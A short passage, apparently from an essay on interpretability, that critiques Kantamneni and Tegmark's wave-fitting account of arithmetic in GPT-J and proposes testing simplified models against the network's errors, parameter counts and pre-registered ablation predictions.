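Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neurons' inputs in GPT-J with fitted waves, but they measured how many answers stayed right. This test should check whether the simplified model makes the same mistakes as the real one. It should at least match more of them than a simple guess does. Predicting "the right answer minus 10" would match almost 46 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers without explaining anything about the network. The comparison should also include the number of adjustable parameters in each account, because an account with enough of them could fit the known errors by chance.

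Researchers could then damage the network and predict the new errors. For example, they could switch off the neurons labelled "result ends in 8" and check whether accuracy falls most for results ending in 8 or, as in the ten-neuron example, for those ending in 7 and 9. If they made these predictions for the sums with operands between 300 and 499 before running the model on them, they would have little room to adjust each account's rules afterwards.
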